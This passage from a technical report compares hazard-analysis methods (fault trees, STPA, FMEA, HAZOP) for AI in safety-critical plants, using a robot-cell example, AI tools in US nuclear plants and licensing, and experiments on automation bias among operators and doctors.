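    - the camera keeps sending an old image;
    - the controller's output sticks;
    - the contacts of the power switch weld shut.

If technicians forget the button once a year and the company tolerates the power staying on afterward once in 500 years, the power can be allowed to stay on in at most one of 500 forgotten stops. This is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002. If the manufacturers' data show that the three conventional faults add up to 0.001, that leaves 0.001 for the classifier, which must not miss more than one person in 1,000.

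The tree sets a requirement for the classifier, but it can't show that the classifier meets it. Suppose the classifier misses five of the 10,000 images of people in the developer's test set, a miss rate of 0.0005, or half the limit. But most people in the test images stand upright in the middle of the cell. If one forgotten stop in ten ends with the technician crouching behind a pallet, and the classifier misses 5 per cent of people in that position, the overall miss rate is about 0.0055, more than five times the limit.

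Taking ten images a second doesn't help much either, because a technician who crouches still for a few seconds produces nearly identical images. If the classifier misses the first, it will probably miss the rest. A designer therefore can't calculate the probability of three misses in a row as 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, which assumes that the misses are independent.

The company could stage entries into the cell. About 3,000 entries without a miss would support a miss rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, provided that they resembled real entries. Running that many trials is manageable, but it is hard to show that the staged entries are close enough to real ones.

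*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap for advanced AI in general. There is little incident history, realistic test environments are impractical, and the events in a scenario depend on each other in ways that are hard to model. The paper recommends structured expert judgement, which analysts update as evidence arrives. For the robot cell, experts might put the miss rate between one in 5,000 and one in 50. An analyst can enter that range in the tree, but it includes rates both above and below the limit.

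Even without the missing number, the tree's structure is useful. Its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event, each consist of a forgotten stop and one other event. Once a technician forgets the button, then, nothing backs up the classifier. A light beam across the gateway that also cuts the power would add a third event to the classifier's cut set. If the beam fails once in 100 demands, independently of the camera, the classifier's limit rises from one miss in 1,000 to one in ten. (Layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards, relies on the same reasoning and needs the same numbers.)

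### STPA

An analyst using STPA first defines the losses that stakeholders won't accept, and then the hazards that can lead to those losses. In the robot cell, the main loss is an injury or death. One hazard is that the arm moves while a person is within reach, and another is that a person is under a part that the gripper no longer holds.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which consists of the commands and feedback. At the top, a production manager sets output targets and the confidence threshold at which the classifier reports "occupied". Below the manager, technicians press the stop and reset buttons. The safety controller cuts and restores power to the robot, which is the controlled process. Feedback runs upwards from the camera through the classifier to the controller and the lamp, and from there to the technicians. The manager gets a weekly count of stoppages.

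In this diagram, the classifier is part of the feedback to the controller and gives no commands. The controller uses this feedback to form its process model, the stored state that records whether the cell is occupied or clear. A wrong label matters because it makes the process model wrong, and a correct label can do the same if the image leaves out part of the cell.

The analyst then takes each command and looks for ways in which it could lead to a hazard. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists the four types of unsafe control action. For the command to cut the power, they could be:

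| Type | Unsafe control action in the robot cell |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller doesn't cut the power when a person comes within reach of the moving arm. |
| Given | The controller cuts the power while the gripper holds a part above a person, and the part falls. |
| Wrong timing | The controller cuts the power after the arm has already reached the person. |
| Wrong duration | The controller cuts the power for too short a time and restores it while a person is still inside. |

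The falling part shows what STPA adds. The classifier is right and the controller responds at once, but the stop itself causes the injury. No accuracy test would reveal this hazard, and a more accurate classifier would make the injury more likely. The safety constraint, which the design must satisfy to prevent the hazard, is that the gripper must hold its part when the power is off.

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could come about. In one causal scenario for the wrong duration, the technician kneels in the blind spot behind the parts table, the label stays "clear" for three seconds, and a colleague who can't see behind the table relies on the green lamp and presses reset. The controller and the colleague both depend on the same camera, so the colleague is not an independent check. A suitable constraint is that the controller must not restore the power until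 a source other than the camera confirms that everyone who entered has left. A key rack at the gateway could meet this constraint if each technician takes a key on the way in and the reset button works only when all the keys are back.

Other scenarios start higher in the diagram. After a week of stoppages caused by jackets on the fence, the manager raises the classifier's confidence threshold for reporting "occupied". The classifier then gives fewer false alarms but misses more people, and the manager's weekly report shows only the drop in false alarms. The constraint here applies to management, for example that nobody may change the threshold without repeating the tests for missed people.

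### STPA studies of AI systems

Several groups have tried STPA on AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to three systems: a linear regression model under development in the Netherlands to warn clinicians of sepsis in preterm infants, an insulin controller based on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and text-to-image software that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams covering stages of development and use. They found that STPA's steps applied with few changes, and turned their adaptation into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE).

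Most of the unsafe control actions they found were functional, such as an insulin pump that doesn't release the necessary dose. Others came from poor design decisions or misuse. For example, the data team for the sepsis model might select variables that already reflect a clinician's suspicion of sepsis, so the model predicts what the clinician already knows. The rest came from poor coordination, such as developers who receive the wrong safety requirements. An FMEA of the finished device would probably include the pump failure but could easily leave out the poor choice of variables and the wrong requirements.

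A hospital rule alone can change the deployment mode of the alert in the sepsis study. The alert is feedback if clinicians are free to ignore it, but if the hospital makes its use mandatory, it constrains what they may decide, and the control diagram has to show it as a command.

The three cases are limited evidence for the method. The lead author did the analyses and checked them against the literature and with experts, but no second team repeated them and no rival method was tried for comparison. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline.

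Other studies concern general-purpose AI inside the companies that develop it. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI company's internal agent, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to study how people might lose control of systems that contain AI. It provides prompts about AI for each part of a control loop (controller, process model, controlled process, sensors, actuators and delays). The prompts cover one simple loop in its operating phase, and do not cover systems with several AI agents or with AI that modifies itself.

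*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with two related methods to analyse a coding agent at a generic AI company. The STPA analysis identified commands that come too late because monitoring or internal procedures are slow. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which examines written plans for an organisation, revealed tasks that the published documents assign to nobody. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in people's work combine, showed how safeguards can weaken even when nothing fails. In the robot cell, a FRAM analyst might find that a manager raises the confidence setting slightly after every false alarm. The study was based on public documents, so it can't show whether the problems it describes occur at any real company.

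For AI that advises operators, the analysis by Larwood and colleagues is closer to daily work. They chart the decision steps of the person and the AI side by side, mark each point where information passes between them, apply their list of failure modes to each point, and trace the effects. In their example, an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly and an AI recommends a new landing sequence to the air traffic controller. If the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, he or she may ignore the AI from then on, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. These reactions need different remedies, which an analyst who recorded only "unclear output" would miss. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often either reaction occurs.

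### Comparisons between methods

These studies show that STPA produces plausible hazards for AI systems. The best numbers on whether it finds more than other methods do come from conventional software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven and had them derive software safety requirements. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

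| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA yielded the most requirements and took the longest, but it still yielded about 10 per cent more requirements per minute than FMEA. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

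The experiment supports STPA only modestly. Each average comes from three group reports, so one strong group could have shifted it. "All requirements" includes only those that at least one group found. The students had little experience in safety analysis, and STPA's inventors designed it for the kind of task the students received. A fault tree was always likely to cover fewer types of requirement because it starts from one known accident.

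In 2023, Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA side by side on an AI system, though without experimental controls. The lead author applied both methods to text-to-image software, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. For preparing training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA 22 unsafe control actions. For integrating the model into a product, the counts were 14 and 16. Many of the findings overlapped. For example, both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words. STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as filtering requirements that reach developers too late to act on. This matches what the robot cell suggests about the manager's setting. But because one person did both analyses, ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

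Other comparisons come from papers that propose their own methods. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, which adds the development process and the detailed functions of the machine-learning model to the control structure. DeepSTPA found more hazards than ordinary STPA but took more time and effort, as one would expect from a larger diagram. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) favours HAZOP as relatively easy to conduct and clearer to communicate, which is a reasonable argument in a process plant, where the staff already know HAZOP.

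Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA for their coding agent. In their view, fault trees assume a clear triggering event, HAZOP assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent, and FMEA examines components one by one. These objections are strong for an agent whose influence spreads gradually through a company, but weaker for the robot cell, which has a fence, a short list of signals and an obvious accident to start the analysis from.

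### Limits, and how to combine the methods

STPA's main limitation is that it produces no probabilities. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA, unlike FMEA, doesn't focus on reliability, failures or the likelihood of a risk. An STPA of the robot cell shows that the classifier must not miss a crouching technician but gives no acceptable miss rate. A company that has to demonstrate a PFD also needs a fault tree or a similar method.

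The results also depend on the analysts. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts with the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make such judgements open to inspection. In the robot cell, an analyst who leaves the production manager out of the control structure will miss the problem with the confidence setting. A second team, or at least a reviewer who draws the control structure independently, is a sensible precaution.

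The lists can also become unmanageable. If the robot cell had five human and automatic controllers with four commands each, the four types would give up to 80 unsafe control actions, and five scenarios for each would make up to 400 scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to propose scenarios and another to group them, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios receive attention. They did not rank their findings because they had no data on frequency or consequences.

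Analysts can start with the worst losses and look for constraints that address many scenarios at once, as the rack of keys does for every restart with someone inside. The analysis can be worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They used STPA to find defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

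FMEA and fault trees have the opposite weakness. They can quantify failures, but only those the analyst already knows about. This was a problem before AI. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, malfunctions in digital control systems more often arise from systemic causes in their design and development. It also warns that connections between digital components are less obvious than wires and pipes, so supposedly separate safeguards may depend on each other. It does not cover risk quantification.

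For the robot cell, it makes sense to sketch the control structure first, because it shows which signals matter and who relies on them. A HAZOP of the classifier's label then defines what the controller must do when the label is missing, late or wrong. FMEA covers the camera, the wiring and the power switch, for which failure data exist. Finally, the fault tree turns the tolerable accident frequency into a limit on how often the classifier may fail. If nobody can show that the classifier meets this limit, the designer has to add another safeguard or give the classifier a smaller role.

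In other deployment modes, the same four methods answer different questions:

| Mode | FMEA | HAZOP | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline support | Which step of the work can introduce an error or miss one? | What if a value in the AI's result is missing, too high or out of date? | Which accidents become possible if the check misses the error? | Who may accept the result, and on what information? |
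| Operator advice | How can the display and its data supply fail? | What if the advice is missing, late or wrong? | Which accidents need only wrong advice and an operator who follows it? | Why might an operator follow bad advice or ignore good advice? |
| AI control with independent protection | Which equipment faults disturb the process? | What does each wrong command do to level, flow or pressure? | How many demands may the AI cause, given the PFD of the protection? | Which commands are unsafe although the AI works as intended? |
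| AI safety function | Which faults in sensors, wiring and outputs can automatic checks detect? | What if the safety signal is missing, late or wrong? | How low must the AI's PFD be? | When is the safety action itself dangerous? |
| Autonomous operation | Which faults must the system survive without help? | Which deviations can it not correct by itself? | Which combinations cause an accident if nobody intervenes? | Which commands can nobody reverse in time? |

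## What can go wrong when an AI only supports engineering and maintenance work?

An engineer can delete a bad output from an offline tool, but only if someone recognises that it is bad. Otherwise the error ends up in the plant as a pipe wall that is too thin, a test interval that is too long or a wrong line in a procedure. The plant may then run normally for years, because much of its safety equipment does nothing until an emergency. An analysis of offline support therefore focuses on what the output changes and who would notice a mistake, and much less on how quickly anyone could react.

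### From a skipped inspection to a reactor trip

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC discuss their turbine example, in which an AI recommends cutting maintenance tasks, under AI systems whose failure has little or no direct effect on safety. The turbine is there to make electricity, not to protect anyone. With a few invented details, the example runs like this:

1. The AI finds that an inspection of the turbine's steam valves hardly ever reveals a defect, and recommends doing it half as often.
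2. A maintenance planner looks at the records, sees the same pattern and agrees.
3. Worn valves begin to stick, and the turbine trips (shuts itself down) although nothing dangerous has happened.
4. The turbine no longer takes the reactor's steam, so the reactor trips too.
5. Each reactor trip is a demand on the systems that stop the nuclear reaction and remove the remaining heat.

The planner's check in step 2 is weak because the records come from years in which technicians did the inspection. The records would show few failures whether the inspection prevented them or they were rare anyway. To find out which is true, the planner needs to know why engineers introduced the inspection, or what happened at a plant that dropped it.

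Suppose the turbine used to cause one reactor trip every two years and now causes three in the same period. If the safety systems fail on one demand in 100,000, the expected accident frequency rises from one in 200,000 years to one in about 67,000, even though the safety systems are as reliable as before. The increase in trips is also hard to detect. At the new rate, there is a 56 per cent chance of at most one trip in the first year, which would not have looked unusual under the old schedule. A rule to restore the old schedule after two trips in a year would have only a 44 per cent chance of being triggered in the first year.

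The three regulators warn that existing engineering practices may not highlight this kind of secondary effect. An analyst can look for it before the change by asking what each reduced task prevents, then tracing the consequences until it is clear whether they affect a safety function.

### Errors made before the accident

A latent error is a mistake that has no visible effect until something else goes wrong. Probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates how often combinations of failures lead to an accident, has long included such errors. Bye explains that analysts use the term "type A failures" for those that people introduce during maintenance. In a typical case, a technician closes a valve to test an emergency pump and forgets to reopen it, which leaves the pump useless until somebody notices.

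To include this in a fault tree, an analyst estimates how often technicians leave the valve closed and how often the later checks miss it. An AI makes both estimates harder because there is little historical data for the first, and the second depends on how well people review the AI's output.

An AI can also repeat one mistake in many places. Suppose two emergency pumps each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 and fail independently, so both fail on one demand in 10,000. A technician's forgetfulness usually disables only one pump, but if a model overestimates the condition of both and engineers double both test intervals, each PFD doubles and both pumps fail on one demand in 2,500, four times as often. The three regulators raise the possibility of common-cause failure where several reactor sites use the same AI.

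Design work can also introduce latent errors. According to Bye, many analysts are discussing whether type A failures will become more dominant, and one possible reason is that AI-aided design may rely on false assumptions. Operators would then have to cope with a weakness that nobody knew about.

### Current use in US nuclear plants

In 2026, companies offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Much of this AI handles documents. ITHome's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the same article, describes paperwork as reactors' main product apart from electricity.

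The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the company Atomic Canyon (2026) released to the North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. The company developed NIVA with three industry bodies, including the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). One part answers questions from technical and regulatory documents, and another finds reports of past events at other plants. The answers include citations to the source records. EPRI was cautious during the pilot, and *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) labelled all the screenshots as unverified output.

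Citations help an engineer check what an answer contains but not what it leaves out. If the search misses the only event report about a valve, the answer won't cite it, and the engineer may conclude that the valve has had no reported problems.

Using a model to rank condition reports by urgency has a similar weakness. Plant staff use these reports to record anything that looks wrong, from a burnt-out lamp to a leaking seal. If the model ranks a leaking seal as low as a burnt-out lamp, the repair may be delayed for months. The model can also correctly rank five reports as minor but fail to flag that all five concern the same pump.

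In weld inspection, the concern is a missed crack. EPRI Journal (2025) describes how inspectors examine the openings in a reactor's steel lid by moving an ultrasonic probe over the metal and looking for cracks in the resulting data. A model could mark suspect places for them, but new kinds of flaw can appear. In the 2000s, routine inspections at two US plants revealed stress corrosion cracking in a nickel alloy used widely in the industry. According to EPRI Journal (2026), the discovery raised doubts about whether the country's pressurised water reactors could keep operating, and the inspection technology of the time had significant limitations. A model trained only on earlier flaws might have missed the new ones.

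Licensing drafts attract the most attention. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that Bill Gates, founder of TerraPower, which is developing the Natrium reactor in Wyoming, said the company uses AI to check its designs and handle paperwork such as permits. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has gone further in a trial with two national laboratories, Microsoft, the start-up Everstar and the NRC. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a DOE team used AI to convert a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, which the department estimates would normally take a team four to six weeks.

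The term "licence application" may overstate what the AI produced. According to the fissionstack blog post *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, the AI was given a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor and produced sections equivalent to an application. The trial therefore did not test whether the AI could produce the safety analysis itself.

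Nearly all the performance figures come from people who build, buy or sponsor these tools. DOE supplied the figure of one day. The start-up Nuclearn claims that its Gamma2 model cuts the time for troubleshooting and writing documents by as much as 98 per cent, and Energy Daily repeats the claim. *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, gives a utility's goal of cutting document searches "from hours to seconds", not a measured result. All three figures concern speed, but a hazard analysis needs data on how many errors the tool made and how many of them the reviewers found.

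### Is writing a safety document safety work?

Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety expert, and Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, support nuclear energy but object to any use of generative AI to speed up licensing. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", partly through the time people spend on licensing.

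*Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025) mainly argues that a licence applicant's documents have to show that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. Engineers reach that understanding by analysing hazards, comparing designs and explaining why the chosen one is safe, and the document records their reasoning. If a language model writes the explanation, the applicant may have the document even though its engineers don't understand the risk.

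Critics also doubt that human review reliably catches errors in AI-drafted text. A model can produce text that looks compliant but misstates a dose limit or omits a condition. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, and a check thorough enough to overcome it could take longer than writing the text. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban.

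The industry replies that experts examine everything. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI can get an expert perhaps "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert has to examine the result and remains responsible. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, told a symposium that experts always validate the output, according to FedScoop. *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* reports that Nuclearn's customers also review and sign off the routine documents its software generates.

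This reply settles who is responsible but not whether the review works. Harter's figure is an informal estimate, and a draft does not show which 10 to 30 per cent still needs work. Review also reduces the time saved. At ten minutes a page, one person needs about 35 hours to read the 208 pages in the DOE trial. At an hour a page, which is plausible if the reviewer traces each claim to a calculation, it takes more than five working weeks. That is far more than a day, though it may still be less work than a whole team does in four to six weeks.

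The critics' numbers are not much better. They cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, but those programmers used early-2025 tools and were not reviewing safety documents. They also cite a 2024 test in which leading models answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. Those models are now old, and they had to answer from memory, while a drafting tool can work from supplied documents. The critics' most relevant source is a 2025 NASA literature review, which found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise it in this kind of work. The NASA researchers warned that the change in the human role "might set the human up to fail".

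The risk depends largely on whether the safety reasoning already exists in another document. In the DOE trial, a reviewer could compare the new text with the original safety analysis and check whether the conversion had lost or altered anything. If an AI drafts the hazard analysis itself, there is no original to compare it with, and nothing in the text shows that a hazard is missing. The critics' argument is convincing for drafting hazard analyses, but it is a weaker case for banning all generative AI in permitting, because much of the paperwork moves established facts from one format to another. The University of Wyoming's project on heat in nuclear fuel also limits the AI's role. Its leader, Laura de Sousa Oliveira, told Cowboy State Daily that the AI will link established computer models and catch common errors, but will not invent new methods.

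Expert review may not last. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could deskill operating, regulatory and research staff. Bye asks whether people who have only reviewed texts, and never written any, will still be able to review them. Khlaaf told 404 Media that AI-generated safety analysis, combined with a goal of under 5 per cent human intervention in normal operation, amounts to a concerted effort to move away from human control.

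### Questions for each use

The three regulators' questions about software tools apply to offline AI in general. The licensing dispute raises a further practical question of whether the reviewer has the time and source material to check the output.

| Use | Can it introduce an error? | Can it miss one? | How can someone check it? | What does the reviewer need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Yes, by misstating a document | Yes, by overlooking a record | Open the cited source and run a second search | The full records and knowledge of the plant |
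| Sorting condition reports | Yes, by giving a serious defect a low priority | Yes, by missing a pattern across reports | Sort a random sample without seeing the AI's ranking | The original reports and access to the equipment |
| Weld inspection | Not in the weld | Yes, by leaving a crack unmarked | Have a second inspector read the raw data | All the ultrasonic data, including unmarked places |
| Maintenance planning | Yes, by making an interval too long | Yes, by overlooking wear | Compare with plants that use other intervals | The original reason for each task |
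| Licensing draft | Yes, by altering a limit or condition | Yes, by omitting a hazard | Trace each claim to an analysis or calculation | Those analyses and enough hours |

A plant can also measure how good its review is by adding known errors to drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. This is better evidence of review quality than a signature. If reviewers find 15 of 20 added errors, they have missed a quarter, so a draft with 12 real errors would still have about three after review. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 errors the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent, and added errors may be easier to find than real ones.

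### How the rules for software tools would apply

IEC 61508 sorts the offline tools that developers use for safety software into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the program that runs in the plant. A T2 tool, such as one that measures test coverage, can miss a defect but can't create one in the program. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the program.

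T2 and T3 tools need documentation that defines their behaviour, and developers have to assess how much they rely on each tool and how it could fail. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence from past use and tests that it behaves as documented. Without that evidence, they have to control the effects of the tool's faults in some other way. A language model that writes shutdown logic belongs in T3, but no document can define what code it will write for every request, so the developers would have to rely on independent review and testing of the code.

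The result is similar in aviation. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. The companion standard, DO-330, sets requirements for five qualification levels. A tool that writes code for the most critical aircraft software needs level 1, which requires a development process about as strict as the one for the aircraft software. A tool that only checks such software needs level 5, or level 4 if developers use its results to justify skipping other work. A large language model is very unlikely to reach level 1 because engineers can't trace requirements into it.

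In aviation, an AI tool would not need to be qualified if experts verified every output, as the industry promises, and their verification met the standard. For critical software, that verification must include specified reviews and tests, some of them by people who did not write the code, so an expert could not just read a draft and sign it.

These rules apply to tools for making software. A maintenance interval or a paragraph in a licence application is not software, so neither standard strictly covers the AI in the turbine example. The nuclear standards IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEC 60880 also set requirements for software tools, and CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest them as a possible starting point for AI. *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI* includes the claim that the NRC regards most AI in the industry as a tool like Excel. The comparison is limited because an engineer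 can inspect every formula in a spreadsheet but cannot check an AI model in the same way.

A plant could apply the T3 logic anyway and treat any AI output that changes equipment, settings or test intervals as a possible source of faults. It would need either evidence for the tool or a documented check of each output. This evidence holds only for one version of the tool in one use, so the plant has to assess the tool again if the supplier replaces the underlying model or someone connects the tool to the control room.

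## Is a human operator an adequate safeguard when an AI gives advice?

A hazard analysis of AI advice to operators usually counts the operator as a safeguard. But the operator may have only ten minutes to judge the advice, while the process keeps changing. A reviewer who doubts an AI-drafted document, by contrast, can put it aside until the next day. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), three safety specialists at the oil company Equinor, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that current approaches rely too much on the user as the last barrier and assume that human oversight is feasible. An analyst should credit the operator's check only if it has a failure rate and some evidence for it, as would be required for a relief valve.

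### An alarm filter

One fault in a large plant can set off hundreds of alarms, more than anyone can read. According to Bye, these alarm floods have been a problem in the process industries for decades, and operators often cope by looking for a pattern in the alarms. An AI could filter the alarms, perhaps to supplement the operators' own analysis.

Suppose a power fault at a chemical plant stops several pumps and sets off 200 alarms in two minutes. An AI filter shows the operator the ten alarms it ranks highest, with a line of text about the likely cause, and moves the rest to a second screen. The sudden stop has also cracked a pipe, and a cooling-water tank is draining. The operator has ten minutes to close a valve before the tank empties.

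| Scenario | What happens | What could still reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vital alarm suppressed | The filter treats the tank's low-level alarm as a side effect of the power fault and moves it to the second screen. | The tank's level gauge |
| Wrong diagnosis accepted | The filter attributes the low level to a stopped pump. The operator restarts the pump, which drains the tank faster. | Flow meters on either side of the crack |
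| Right diagnosis rejected | The filter reports a leak. The operator has seen three false leak reports this month and ignores it. | A colleague who checks the level |
| Advice too late | The filter reports the leak after eight minutes, but closing the valve takes three. | The level gauge, if someone looked at it earlier |
| Attention drawn away | The advice on the power fault is right. The operator works through it and never looks at the tank. | A second operator who watches the gauges |

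An operator can question a doubtful diagnosis, but a suppressed alarm is especially hard to catch because nothing on the main screen looks wrong and the alarm list seems complete. The advice can also draw the operator's attention away from the tank without the filter making any error, so even a perfect accuracy score would not rule this scenario out. Larwood and colleagues add the case of a recommendation that changes so often that nobody can act on it.

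Late advice may look harmless on paper if the analyst assumes that people react at once. Aircraft designers have made that mistake about pilots.

### What the operator's check is worth

When the AI is wrong, the operator's check is the second factor in a short formula:

chance of a harmful action = chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the operator fails to catch the error, given that the AI is wrong

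Bye mentions that AI engineers might consider 94 per cent correct answers good, which is an error rate of 6 per cent. If, for illustration, the operator misses one in ten of these errors, the chance of a harmful action is 0.06 × 0.10, or 0.6 per cent per disturbance. If the operator misses half of them, it is 3 per cent. In a plant with 20 such disturbances a year, the lower rate would mean a harmful action about every eight years, and the higher rate one about every 20 months.

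Nuclear process control requires failure rates of about one in a million, according to Bye, and neither result is close to that. To reach that rate with this AI, the operator could miss at most one error in 60,000. Automatic protection can still prevent the accident, as long as it doesn't depend on the filter or the operator.

The formula leaves out the cases in which the AI is right but the operator still goes wrong. If the operator errs in 2 per cent of the cases where the AI is right, this adds 0.94 × 0.02, or 1.9 per cent. With a miss rate of 50 per cent, the operator then goes wrong in 4.9 per cent of all disturbances. An operator who misjudges 10 per cent of disturbances without the AI would do better with it on average, even while accepting half its mistakes.

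But the average mostly reflects routine disturbances, and an AI is least reliable in unusual ones. If the AI errs in 40 per cent of the rare, severe disturbances, the same operator errs in about 21 per cent of them. Working without the AI would be safer in those cases if the operator's unaided error rate stayed below 21 per cent.

Records of how operators perform without the AI would give the right miss rate for AI errors only if the AI's mistakes were spread evenly over easy and difficult cases. In that case, operators who misread one disturbance in ten would be expected to miss one AI error in ten.

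Suppose that 80 of 100 disturbances are clear and 20 are ambiguous. Operators on their own misread two of the clear ones and eight of the ambiguous ones, ten in all. The AI misreads one clear case and five ambiguous ones. Even if operators ignored the AI's advice completely, they would still misread about two of those six cases, a miss rate of about one in three.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking, and it can grow as the AI improves. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that a person may stop monitoring a system because it usually works well, and so no longer be an effective backup. If better training data cut an AI filter's error rate from 6 to 1 per cent, but the share of errors the operator missed rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the chance of a harmful action would stay at 0.6 per cent.

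An operator may also distrust a system that is always right. Bye calls any mismatch between a user's trust and the system's performance "miscalibrated trust". Engineers often say "trust" when they mean the quality of the system itself, which Bye prefers to call "trustworthiness". Improving the model makes it more trustworthy, but may leave the operator's trust as badly matched to its performance as before.

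### Experiments with wrong advice

The most direct measurements of the second factor come from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

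| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. Their error rate with good advice was about 18 per cent, and an analyst who assumed the same rate for bad advice would have underestimated their errors by a factor of three.

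This experiment used no real AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against generalising the figures to practice for that reason. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers also acknowledged not testing the radiologists without the suggestions, so some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been difficult anyway. Choosing a wrong category also does not necessarily mean missing a cancer.

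A smaller experiment on brain scans includes the missing comparison between readings with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 cases both ways. In some cases, the AI marked harmless features as suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment, although 30 readings per group is very few.

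These false findings resemble false alarms. The suppressed alarm in the chemical plant is more like a cancer that the AI overlooks. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of such errors. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images less. This is some of the best evidence that advice can make people inspect less for themselves, and it suggests that operators may not pay much attention to a gauge next to the filtered list.

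Language models give advice in sentences, which a reader might find easier to question than a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

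Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If these averages cover all six cases and the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice as large. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but that was not enough to protect them from its errors.

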